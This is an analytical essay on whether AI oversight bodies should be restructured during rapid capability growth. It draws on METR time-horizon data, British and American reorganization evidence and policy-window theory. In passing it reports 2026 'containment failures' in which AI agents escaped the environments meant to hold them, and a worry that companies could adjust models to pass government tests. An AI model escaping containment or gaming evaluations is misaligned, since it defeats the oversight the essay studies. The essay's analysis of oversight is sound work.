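# Should AI oversight bodies be restructured while AI capabilities are changing fast?

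## Oversight bodies, restructuring and the pace of AI

An AI oversight body is a public organization that tests, monitors or regulates AI developers or their systems. Restructuring one means creating, merging, splitting, moving or abolishing it, or changing whom it reports to. Several governments are doing this while AI systems improve from month to month. Even people who agree that AI needs stronger oversight disagree about whether to restructure these bodies now.

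In the United States, for example, a small unit of the Commerce Department tests advanced AI models for the federal government. It has been renamed twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so this section calls it "the US AI center". According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

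Proposals for stronger oversight were before Congress in 2026, including the FRONTIER Act, which Kelley (2026) covered in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A narrower bill would write the existing center into law, and a House panel advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Suppose Congress now creates a regulator that can compel developers to hand over models for testing and can block a dangerous release. The regulator would need testers, and the obvious candidates are the center's staff, who already know the models and the people who build them. The government could move them into the new agency, or close the center and let the agency hire afresh. Either way, the testers would spend some months changing jobs while developers kept releasing models. If the government instead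 left the center alone, the regulator might begin with the power to block dangerous models but no staff able to identify them.

### What oversight bodies do

Most of the work depends on testing. Testers run evaluations, which are standardized trials of what a model can do, and red-team exercises, in which people play the attacker and look for ways past a model's safeguards. Both require specialists in machine learning and in the dangerous subject itself, such as hacking or biology. The tests are also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of a new set of 50 tasks, each of which would take a skilled person 32 hours. Before any model was tested, having two people attempt each task to set a human standard would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars. That is a tenth of the US AI center's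 annual budget.

Testers also need access, and developers can set the terms where no law compels them to give it. In the United States, testing depends on developers' consent. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Anthropic, for example, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A public body with a statutory right to inspect would not have to negotiate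 for access, though it would still have to protect trade secrets.

Collecting incident reports requires fewer scientists and more legal authority. Companies have little reason to report their own failures voluntarily, so the body needs a law requiring developers to report them, some protection for employees who come forward, and analysts who can spot patterns. It can do much of this without examining a model directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that the lack of such reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

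Setting rules requires lawyers and engineers who can work together, authority from the legislature, and information held mostly by the companies. It also requires people who stay on to revise the rules. Some current rules, for instance, base a developer's obligations on how much computing power went into training its model. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds.

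An oversight body needs few staff to order a halt to a release or a training run, but it does need both a legal power backed by penalties and evidence that will survive a challenge in court. That evidence comes from tests and incident reports, so a body without its own testers has to rely on someone else's judgment, quite possibly the developer's.

In car safety, a single US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The US AI center tests models with the developers' agreement, and ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research.

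### Kinds of restructuring

"Reorganization" covers changes of very different weight.

| Kind | What happens | Staff | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | The body gets a new name, perhaps a new mission statement | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New reporting line | A different official supervises the body | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Transfer | The body moves into another department | Move with it, though some may leave | Pass to the new parent |
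| Merger | Two or more bodies become one | Combine; duplicate posts may go | Combine, often under a new law |
| Split | One body becomes two or more | Divide | Divide |
| Abolition | The body closes | Disperse | Lapse or pass elsewhere |
| New creation | A body starts from nothing | New hires, some perhaps from existing bodies | Whatever the founding law or order grants |

Renaming a body and changing whom it reports to are the only changes that leave its staff and powers untouched. A new name alone hardly counts as restructuring, but a new reporting line does, because it can change what the body does. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the US AI center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the center's findings could now be softened to suit the industry. Others think closeness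 to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

Real cases can also fit more than one row of the table. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to two officials who were already co-managing the center. This would be partly a new reporting line and partly a transfer, and three senior people account for a good deal of the experience in so small a unit. Creating a new body can also take experienced staff from existing ones, even if no law changes them, when the new body pays better and recruits from the same small pool of specialists.

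### Capacity, gap, loss and lead time

Oversight capacity is what a body can do in practice, given its staff, money, legal powers, information and working relationships. A new statute supplies only the legal powers. The oversight gap is the difference between the capacity a body needs and the capacity it has. Some authors call this a capability gap, but "capability" usually refers to what an AI system can do, so "capacity" is a clearer word for what overseers can do. The distinction matters because capabilities can grow while capacity stays the same. A developer can release a much more capable model overnight, which widens the gap at the testing unit even if its staff are as good at their jobs as before.

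Transition loss is the temporary fall in oversight capacity that a restructuring causes. Lead time is the time between the decision to create or restructure a body and the point when it can do its job.

Suppose a unit can test eight major models a year in a country where developers release twelve, so its oversight gap is four. The government decides to fold the unit into a new agency. Some testers leave and the rest lose weeks to new contracts and security clearances, so they test only five models in the first year. The transition loss is three, and that year's gap grows to seven. The agency reaches full strength two years after the decision and can then test sixteen models a year, so the lead time is two years.

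Doubling the agency's capacity from eight models a year to sixteen leaves it with room to spare if developers still release twelve. If they now release twenty, the gap is four, the same as before the restructuring, but it would have been twelve had the government left the old unit alone. Most of the argument over restructuring is about whether the remaining gap of four or the avoided gap of twelve matters more.

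Transition loss and lead time need not go together. A body built from scratch has a lead time, often a long one, but causes no transition loss if it takes no staff from existing bodies. A hurried transfer can be completed quickly but cause heavy losses while it lasts.

Counting models is crude because the need for oversight rises unevenly. A capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is large enough to change what oversight must cover. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. From then on, a testing unit without biologists had an oversight gap, even if it employed many programmers.

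### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is METR's time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore fails at about half of the tasks that take a skilled human 27 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

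The longest time horizon for a public model in METR's report of November 2026 is 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled around every seven months, according to an earlier update by METR (2026). Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year at the old rate and about tenfold at the new one. Another year at the new rate would take the horizon from 27 hours to roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

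The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks. In its January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, illustrates how noisy the horizon estimates are. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3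 to 66, and by March Cotra thought the guess much too conservative. The November estimate, on a harder set of tasks, was not far above 24 hours.

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon also do not always represent equal increases in task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a bigger problem for the early part of the trend than for the recent part, because above half an hour the relation between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a human is close to regular.

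A more damaging objection concerns the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's results on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied, which calls the rate into question as well as the level. Whether an overseer can rely on METR's pace probably depends on the danger. It may be a fair guide for break-ins to computer systems, because their success is easy to check, much like success on the tasks where models improve fastest. For messier work, it is likely to be too fast.

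Designing tests for AI models is messy work of this sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models are now "borderline above the bar". An oversight body that loses its testers in a reorganization cannot yet count on AI to replace them.

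### The pace of legislation

Most major kinds of restructuring require legislation. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. By the arithmetic above, time horizons would grow about elevenfold in two years at the old rate and a hundredfold at the new one. The hundredfold figure is a poor basis for planning because trends change. But even elevenfold growth would mean that legislators are designing a body for much weaker systems than the ones it will oversee when it starts work.

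Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes easing this dilemma with quarterly or half-yearly reviews and with controls that tighten automatically when models cross set thresholds. The framework is so far untested, and it needs people to carry out the reviews. Restructuring makes the dilemma worse because it often interrupts the work of the people who would gather the evidence.

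There are three main positions on what a government should do. The first is that it should not restructure an oversight body while the danger is rising, because restructuring weakens the body for a year or more. The second is that the present bodies are too weak to be worth protecting, and that a government must use a policy window to replace or reform them. A policy window is a short period, often after a shock, in which a major law or reform can pass. The third is that a government should add new capacity without dismantling the old. Where a body must be replaced, supporters of this position would insist on dual running, which means keeping the old body at work until its successor has shown that it can take over.

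## The case against restructuring during rapid change

British prime ministers can create and abolish departments almost at will, and many senior officials wish they would do it less. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, said that the "frictional cost" of changing departments "very often does exceed the benefit", according to Hallsworth, White and Halpern. They also report another senior official's advice to anyone thinking of creating a new department: "don't". Applied to AI oversight, the argument goes like this:

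1. Restructuring an oversight body causes a transition loss.
2. The loss lasts for months, and sometimes for years.
3. While AI is changing fast, a working oversight body could prevent a lot of harm in those months.
4. So governments should put off restructuring until the pace slows.

Someone who accepts this argument can still think the present bodies are badly designed. Even if a new agency would be excellent in two years, a testing unit could miss a dangerous model in the meantime because its staff are busy moving there. The best-known American example of failure after a reorganization is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which failed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, little more than two years after the government moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security.

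### Where the loss comes from

The most obvious cause is that leaders have to manage the reorganization on top of their usual work. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), a study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, drew on interviews with 34 officials and outside experts. Top officials described running a department's daily business while still designing the department. The team that set up the Department of Energy and Climate Change in 2008 had one night to prepare. Over the next three months it had to recruit senior managers, find offices for 1,000 people and negotiate a budget, according to *Reorganising central government* (2010) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The auditors also surveyed bodies that had been through a reorganization. Of those that answered, 77% rated senior managers' time as a moderate or high cost,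 more than for any other item.

Creating an American department requires an act of Congress, but that does not guarantee more time to prepare. According to an adviser quoted in Moore's *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a ‘cautionary tale’*, the Department of Homeland Security had to open 60 days after its founding law passed, and many of its first leaders already held other government posts.

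Reorganization also gives people a reason to leave, and those with the best outside offers can leave most easily. In 2020 Britain merged its aid department, DfID, into the Foreign Office. Annual turnover among senior civil servants rose from 7.6% before the merger to 11.7% in 2022–23, according to National Audit Office figures in Dunton (2025). Some of the rise may reflect the arrival of DfID's staff, whose turnover was already about 11%. A union leader told Dunton that unhappy aid officials were well connected and had plenty of other places to work.

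Governments sometimes pay staff to leave during a restructuring. In 2007, three British equality commissions offered severance to all their staff shortly before a new Equality and Human Rights Commission replaced them, and the new commission had little say in who took it. It opened 140 people short, more than a quarter of its planned staff, with only 10 of its 25 director posts filled. It then hired seven of the people who had taken severance to work as consultants.

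Legal authority can become unclear too. The power to demand documents or inspect a company usually belongs to a named body, so a law that abolishes the body must also transfer its powers, open cases and agreements. If the drafters miss something, a company has grounds to refuse a demand or inspection. Ordinary British departments mostly avoid this problem because they have no legal existence of their own. But when Tony Blair announced a Department for Constitutional Affairs in 2003, the plan included changes to the judiciary that needed legislation, which Parliament did not pass until 2005. An oversight body with statutory powers is more likely to face this kind of delay than most departments.

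Restructuring also means spending money on computer systems, pay scales and contracts. In the National Audit Office's estimate, redundancy payments and pay rises to bring staff onto the same scale made up 29% of all costs, and information technology about a fifth. Johnstone reported in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (2019) that the Department for Work and Pensions, created in 2001, cost Britain £173 million to set up, including £140 million to align salaries. The Institute for Government calls that case an outlier, but the Treasury makes bodies pay for reorganizations out of their existing budgets, which leaves less money for their normal work. According to Dunton, bad computer systems after the Foreign Office merger also hampered Britain's response to the fall of Kabul and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

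Restructuring also weakens working relationships. In 2016 Britain moved universities policy from its business department to its education department, and officials told the Institute for Government that this weakened the link between universities and business. Much of what an overseer knows is not written down, and the files that do exist can go missing in a move. An experienced tester knows which engineer at a company gives straight answers and which odd result last year turned out to be a fault in the test, and a replacement has to learn this from scratch.

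Finally, regulated companies may take advantage of the restructuring. A company that expects a new inspector next year has a reason to delay its reports, dispute who is in charge and lobby over the design of the new body. This is plausible, but it has the least evidence of all the causes. The National Audit Office left effects on outside parties out of its cost estimate.

### How large the loss is

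The National Audit Office estimated the past and expected costs of the 51 most significant reorganizations of British central government between May 2005 and June 2009 at £780 million, or about £15 million each. It had identified 93 reorganizations in that period, most involving arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, as regulators often do. Finance directors reported £550 million of the costs in questionnaires, and the auditors had no time to check their answers directly, according to *Reorganising central government Methodology* (2010). The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers filled gaps in the answers with averages from similar reorganizations, which added the other £230 million.

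Nearly 30% of the best-known figure for the cost of British reorganizations comes from a model. The figure also measures spending, not the work lost during a transition. To assess lost work, the auditors asked only whether morale and productivity had fallen. Two-thirds of departments reported an initial fall in both. Among arm's-length bodies, half reported a fall in morale but only a quarter reported a fall in productivity. This weakens the argument, because arm's-length bodies are the closest match to an AI oversight body. However, the answers came from finance directors, who may be slow to notice or admit a decline in other people's work.

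The £780 million also doesn't subtract any benefits. Of the 31 arm's-length bodies that gave a clear answer, 47% said the benefits of their reorganization already exceeded the costs, and nearly all the rest expected them to. But the auditors concluded that nobody could demonstrate value for money, since many bodies had never worked out what the benefits would be or tracked the costs.

In 2010 the Institute for Government estimated that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million in its first year for extra staff and buildings. Its 2019 report, *Creating and dismantling government departments*, kept that figure and added up to £34 million for lost productivity. The £34 million is based on the assumption, which the Institute considers conservative, that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months.

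That is 4% of the organization's output while the disruption lasts, or about 3.3% of a year's work. The imaginary testing unit in the previous section could test eight models a year and lost three of those tests in a merger. On the Institute's assumption, it would lose about a quarter of one test. But the assumption covers only people who stay and work more slowly. If the unit opened a quarter short of staff, as the equality commission did, it would lose around two tests a year until it filled the posts. The first premise of the argument is therefore much stronger for a restructuring that drives people out than for one that only distracts them.

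How long the loss lasts is also uncertain. It lasts ten months in the 2019 estimate, but the Institute's 2010 study found that a new department takes at least two years to settle and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. The Foreign Office merger took more than two years to complete. Disruption can also begin before the change takes effect. Changes to British arm's-length bodies took effect an average of 16 months after they were announced. Managers can use that time to plan, but staff may also spend it worrying about their jobs and looking for others.

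### Bodies that governments reorganize repeatedly

Researchers at the University of Antwerp have studied what happens to public bodies that are reorganized repeatedly. Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest, Bjorn Kleizen and their colleagues used databases that record every structural change to public bodies in Norway and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They compared each body's history with surveys or staff records.

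Kleizen (2020), in *Legacies of the past*, explains how one of the Flemish studies turned a history into a number. Each change gets a strength $s$, from 1 for a new name or a new ministry to 3 for absorbing or losing a unit. The researchers divide the strength by the number of years since the change, square the result and add up the changes:

$$\sum \left(\frac{s}{\text{years since the change}}\right)^2$$

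Absorbing another unit adds 2.25 to a body's score if it happened two years ago, but only 0.09 if it happened ten years ago. The researchers chose this steep discount themselves, so a high score mostly means a lot of recent change. They then divide each score by the average for all the bodies.

| What the researchers measured | Data | Result in bodies with more restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Absence from work | 34 Flemish bodies, 2012–2016 | More absence |
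| Keeping quiet about problems or proposals | 1,077 civil servants in about 40 Norwegian agencies | More silence |
| A culture that favors experiment and risk-taking | Top managers of 45 Flemish bodies, 2013 | A weaker culture of this kind |
| Freedom to set the body's own strategy | The same survey of top managers | Less freedom, in the managers' view |

*Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?* (Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen, 2019), the absence study, is the most convincing of these because it follows the same bodies over several years and uses absence records, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. Absence rose disproportionately as restructuring became more intense. *De impact van veelvuldige structurele hervormingen op publieke organisaties* (Verlinden, Van Doninck and colleagues, 2021) explains the pattern with an older theory from organizational psychology,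 in which people under threat become rigid. Managers keep decisions to themselves and insist on the rules, and their staff avoid risks and stick to familiar routines.

The results on silence and freedom matter most for oversight. A tester who finds that a popular model is dangerous must be willing to say so, perhaps to a superior who does not want to hear it. Kleizen also found that staff of repeatedly restructured bodies pay more attention to political signals, and warns that this could affect supervisory agencies that are meant to be independent.

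There are good reasons to be cautious about these studies. Kleizen acknowledges that the Norwegian data cannot rule out reverse causation, because an agency whose staff hide problems may fail more visibly, and ministers may restructure it for that reason. In the Flemish surveys, one top manager answered for each organization. The study of organizational culture also leaves out the founding and closing of bodies, so it is of little use to a government that wants to create a new regulator.

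The studies are also about repeated reorganization. Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues write in *Repetitive reform* that the effects of a single reorganization usually fade once people get used to the new arrangements, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing against reform. Their work is a better argument against restructuring the same body every year or two than against restructuring it once, even at a bad moment. That warning is still relevant to the US AI center, which has had two new names and may lose senior officials to the White House.

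### Why AI oversight may suffer more

A department of several thousand people can lose a few experts in a restructuring and carry on. A small testing unit may have only two people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, and if both leave, that testing stops. An average productivity loss of 3% would not describe that damage well. AI developers hire from the same small pool of specialists and can pay them far more than a government can. DfID's aid experts could also find work elsewhere, but AI testers' alternatives probably pay better.

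A restructured body may lose access to AI models even more easily than it loses staff. A crash-test agency can still buy cars after a reorganization, but where AI testing is voluntary, a body can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. The developer does so under terms negotiated with that particular body, and often because it trusts particular people there. A successor body may have to negotiate again, and the developer can ask for better terms or delay. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment give an idea of how much depends on such terms.

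In other ways, a small AI body would lose less from restructuring. It has few payrolls to merge and few offices to close, and such expenses make up most of the large sums in the British estimates. Setting up a Whitehall department costs £15 million, which is more than the US AI center's entire annual budget, so that figure is a poor guide to what moving the center would cost.

A closer comparison is the Office of the Third Sector, a unit of about 60 people that worked on policy for charities. The British government assembled it in 2006 from parts of two departments and put it in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. Its budget took three to four months to agree. Files disappeared when staff transferred their data. Some people came on loan because their pay grades did not exist in the Cabinet Office, and later went back. Yet more than three-quarters of the charities and officials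 who answered a National Audit Office survey thought the unit had succeeded in giving charities more influence in government, though only 35 of the 94 people or organizations surveyed replied. Being close to the prime minister also more clearly helps a unit that promotes charities than one that tests AI models.

### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone denies that restructuring causes some loss, but it is hard to tell how much of the trouble after a reorganization comes from the reorganization itself, because governments tend to reorganize bodies that are already in trouble. The Institute for Government writes, for instance, that the Ministry of Justice took over the management of offenders from a "failing" Home Office. If the service had then done badly, it would have been easy to blame the move. A fair test would compare troubled bodies that governments restructured with equally troubled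 ones they left alone. Neither the Institute nor the National Audit Office had such a comparison, and even the Antwerp absence study cannot fully replace one, since a body's other problems may worsen over the same years.

This bias makes restructuring look worse than it is, but other errors understate its costs. The National Audit Office's total leaves out 42 reorganizations, most of the costs to other bodies and all the work lost while new organizations got up to speed. Governments' own forecasts can understate costs even more. When Britain set out to abolish more than 260 public bodies, the Cabinet Office expected the transition to cost £425 million, but the auditors thought it could reach £830 million (Johnstone, 2012, *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO*). Ministers' promises that a restructuring will be cheap and quick probably deserve some skepticism.

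However, a change can succeed despite a rushed start. The Department of Energy and Climate Change had one night to prepare, yet officials interviewed by the Institute for Government counted it among the most successful changes of the previous 30 years and thought it made sense to put energy and climate policy together. The Institute argues in *Ministers should not forget the human side of rearranging departments* that disruption "is not, on its own, a sufficient reason" to avoid a change. A government also has to consider what it would gain, which the four steps of the argument leave out.

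They also give no reason to expect a better time. If AI keeps improving at its present pace for ten years, a rule against restructuring during rapid change would prevent any restructuring for that whole decade. The National Audit Office proposed a more limited approach for British departments. Most staff would stay where they were for a "cool-off" period, while ministers relied on a small support team and new reporting lines. After two years the government would review the arrangement and decide whether a more permanent change was needed. This avoids much of the loss, but AI can change a lot in two years.

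The third premise, about preventable harm, sets AI apart from most of government. If METR's recent doubling time held, time horizons would grow almost sevenfold during the ten months of disruption that the Institute for Government assumes. An overseer distracted for that long could miss more than one capability jump. The trouble in Kabul showed that a crisis can arrive before a restructured body's computers work.

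Even when the danger from AI is large, the existing oversight body may be able to prevent little of the harm. Suppose a body can test a model only if the developer agrees, and cannot stop a release whatever it finds. It may still prevent some harm by warning the developer or the government. But if neither has to listen, the public loses much less when restructuring distracts the body than one would expect from the size of the danger. The argument against restructuring is therefore strongest for a body that already works well, and weaker the less the body can do.

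## The case for restructuring now

In 2023 the British government asked the leading AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, so that its testers could examine the models from the inside. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials decided keeping the companies friendly mattered more, because the testers relied on access the companies could withhold.

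Four arguments support restructuring a weak oversight body now. First, a weak body has little to lose. Second, it needs powers that only a new law can give. Third, such laws rarely pass outside short policy windows. Fourth, restructuring later would happen at a more dangerous time. Hardly anyone makes all four arguments together, and they do not all support the same kind of restructuring.

### Little to lose

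Restructuring an oversight body cannot take away capacity it never had. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that state institutions lack enforcement power and technical capacity, and that private investment far exceeds what states can do. The US AI center fits that description because its budget is small and its tests are voluntary. Related bodies are no stronger. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm notes that a national AI advisory committee and a board that reviewed major cyberattacks have gone dormant or closed, in one case in the middle of an investigation.

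Some arithmetic shows why a weak starting point matters. Suppose a body can test $c$ models a year and closes completely for $T$ years while the government builds a successor that can test $C$. The closure costs $cT$ tests, and once the successor opens it makes them up in

$$\frac{cT}{C-c}$$

years. Take a closure of one year and a successor that tests sixteen models a year. If the old body could test eight, the successor needs a full year to catch up. If the old body could test only two, it needs about seven weeks.

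The timing of tests matters, because a test next year cannot undo the release of a dangerous model this year. A body without legal powers can also do important work. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot order a company to do anything, but according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and they report these gaps to the companies to fix. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A reorganization that spring could have prevented that work.

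A government has to look at what an oversight body does before deciding that restructuring it would risk little. If the body is weak mainly because it is underfunded, a bigger budget would help without restructuring.

### Powers that need a law

Funding alone would not give a tester the power to demand an unreleased model or block its release. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments", and asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements, including common testing and clear rules for reporting incidents. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is asking for rules that would bind the company, but wants them to cover only the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems.

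Britain's experience shows what testers have to bargain over when they lack legal powers. The companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. The testers would be working on the companies' computers, and they worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To test whether a model could help someone build a dangerous virus, the testers would ask about a harmless one that required similar skills. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it was hard to avoid a friendly relationship with the companies "in a purely voluntary regime". The Labour Party promised binding rules before it won the 2024 election. Nearly two years later, The New York Times reported that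 the institute still had no regulatory power and that the companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their best models.

A law also lasts longer than an executive order. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay on how to design AI laws that survive hostile governments, points out that President Trump's administration rescinded President Biden's AI order in its first week. The administration would have needed Congress to repeal a statute.

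All of this supports a new law, but a legislature can give new powers to an existing body without restructuring anything. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend something similar, that governments give their AI institutes formal mandates to respond to a crisis and enough money to carry them out. Someone who prefers a new regulator can reply that testing and regulating fit badly together, because a company may show a friendly tester things that it would hide from an official who can block its product. That is a good reason to keep the regulator separate from the testers, but not to close or move the testers.

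### Policy windows

If oversight needs a new law, the next question is when one can pass. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known answer in 1984, in a book about how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. People often imagine that politicians notice a problem, ask officials for options and pick the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon rejected this picture. Kingdon described three "streams" that run separately and in no fixed order:

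- In the problem stream, politicians come to see something as a problem, often because of a dramatic event. They can attend to only a few problems at once, and their attention soon moves on.
- In the policy stream, researchers, officials and interest groups work on proposals, often for years. A proposal has to look workable, affordable and acceptable to the public before politicians will take it seriously.
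- In the politics stream, elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups change what politicians are willing to do.

A policy window opens when Kingdon's three streams (problems, policies and politics) come together. Someone, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, then has to connect a proposal to the problem getting attention, but most windows close before anyone uses them. The proposal usually has to be ready beforehand, because attention moves on faster than anyone can draft a major law.

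The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act is a good example. In March 2020, a national commission on cybersecurity published more than 80 recommendations. Nine months later, Americans learned that hackers had broken into government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Congress drew heavily on the recommendations for the act, which it passed in 2022 and which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to the government. According to gabsherm, the government carried out about 80% of the commission's recommendations within five years. The example gives weaker support for creating a new agency, because Congress took more than a year to pass the act and sent the reports to an existing cybersecurity agency.

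Several writers think an AI crisis could open a window of this kind. An essay in Asterisk argues that a security breach, a shock to the job market or a sign of coming catastrophe could force Congress to act, as the pandemic did. Of the essay's two examples, the 2021 infrastructure law won votes from both parties, but the American Rescue Plan passed without any Republican votes, so it is better evidence of what one party can do when it controls Congress. Wilkinson and colleagues make a similar argument about international agreements. They think the United States and China have too little reason to cooperate now and that better-designed summits will not change that, but that a crisis could make cooperation possible for a while.

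The shock may already have happened. In the weeks before 24 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's institute all announced serious "containment failures", in which AI agents got out of the environments meant to hold them. On that date, the Institute for Law & AI (2026) held an event about the failures with a Washington think tank. Lehane's article, published about two weeks later, urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* puts the best moment slightly later, between the November 2026 midterm elections and the primaries that follow.

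Kingdon's account is better at explaining past laws than at identifying an open window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, support the framework but report a common criticism that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. If a law passes, one can always say that a window was open. People have also been announcing AI windows for some time. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* dates one to 2022. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described another and warned that such windows "do not remain open indefinitely". More than a year later, Lehane wrote that the window was open "for now". These repeated announcements make it harder to believe that any particular month is the last chance. But none of these windows has yet given the United States an AI regulator with power to block a release, so people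 who tell Congress to wait for a better moment have little evidence that waiting will produce one.

### The cost of waiting

If danger keeps rising, restructuring early does less harm than restructuring later. This follows from the same reasoning used against restructuring, that distracting an overseer does the most harm when danger is rising. Suppose a restructuring disrupts a body for ten months whenever it happens, and the harm that the body could prevent doubles every year. Restructuring in two years would then allow four times as much preventable harm as restructuring today, even before counting the harm from two more years under a bad design.

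*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes a similar argument about the US government's own use of AI. It argues that agencies that move slowly now are more likely to adopt AI in a rush later, perhaps after a crisis, when they will have less time for testing. By then the AI systems will also be more dangerous to use without careful testing, and the government will have less bargaining power over the companies that make them. These points all apply fairly well to oversight bodies. But Vaintrob recommends starting early so that the change can be gradual, which is rather different from rebuilding an agency quickly because an opportunity has arisen.

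The calculation also depends on the body needing restructuring sooner or later, and only once. Tech Policy Press warns that the window of 2022 opened before most of the dangerous abilities had appeared, so legislators tried to write rules for systems that did not yet exist. A government that designs an agency too early may have to redesign it after learning more, and would then go through two disruptions. But if AI keeps changing, an agency designed in 2028 could also be out of date by 2030. Waiting would help only if legislators learned enough in the meantime to make the design last longer.

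### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

Creating a new body also counts as restructuring, and Britain has shown that a government can do it quickly. In April 2023 the government set up a taskforce to test advanced AI, modeled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that the science and technology department, with about 1,500 civil servants, then employed one researcher who specialized in the most advanced AI and who had interrupted a PhD to work there.

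| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government sets up the taskforce |
| June 2023 | The department has one specialist, with three years' experience |
| September 2023 | The researchers have more than 50 years' experience between them |
| October 2023 | They have 150 years' experience and 11 partner organizations |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| Early 2024 | The government announces that the institute has tested a model before release |
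| May 2024 | The institute has over 30 technical researchers and publishes its first test results |

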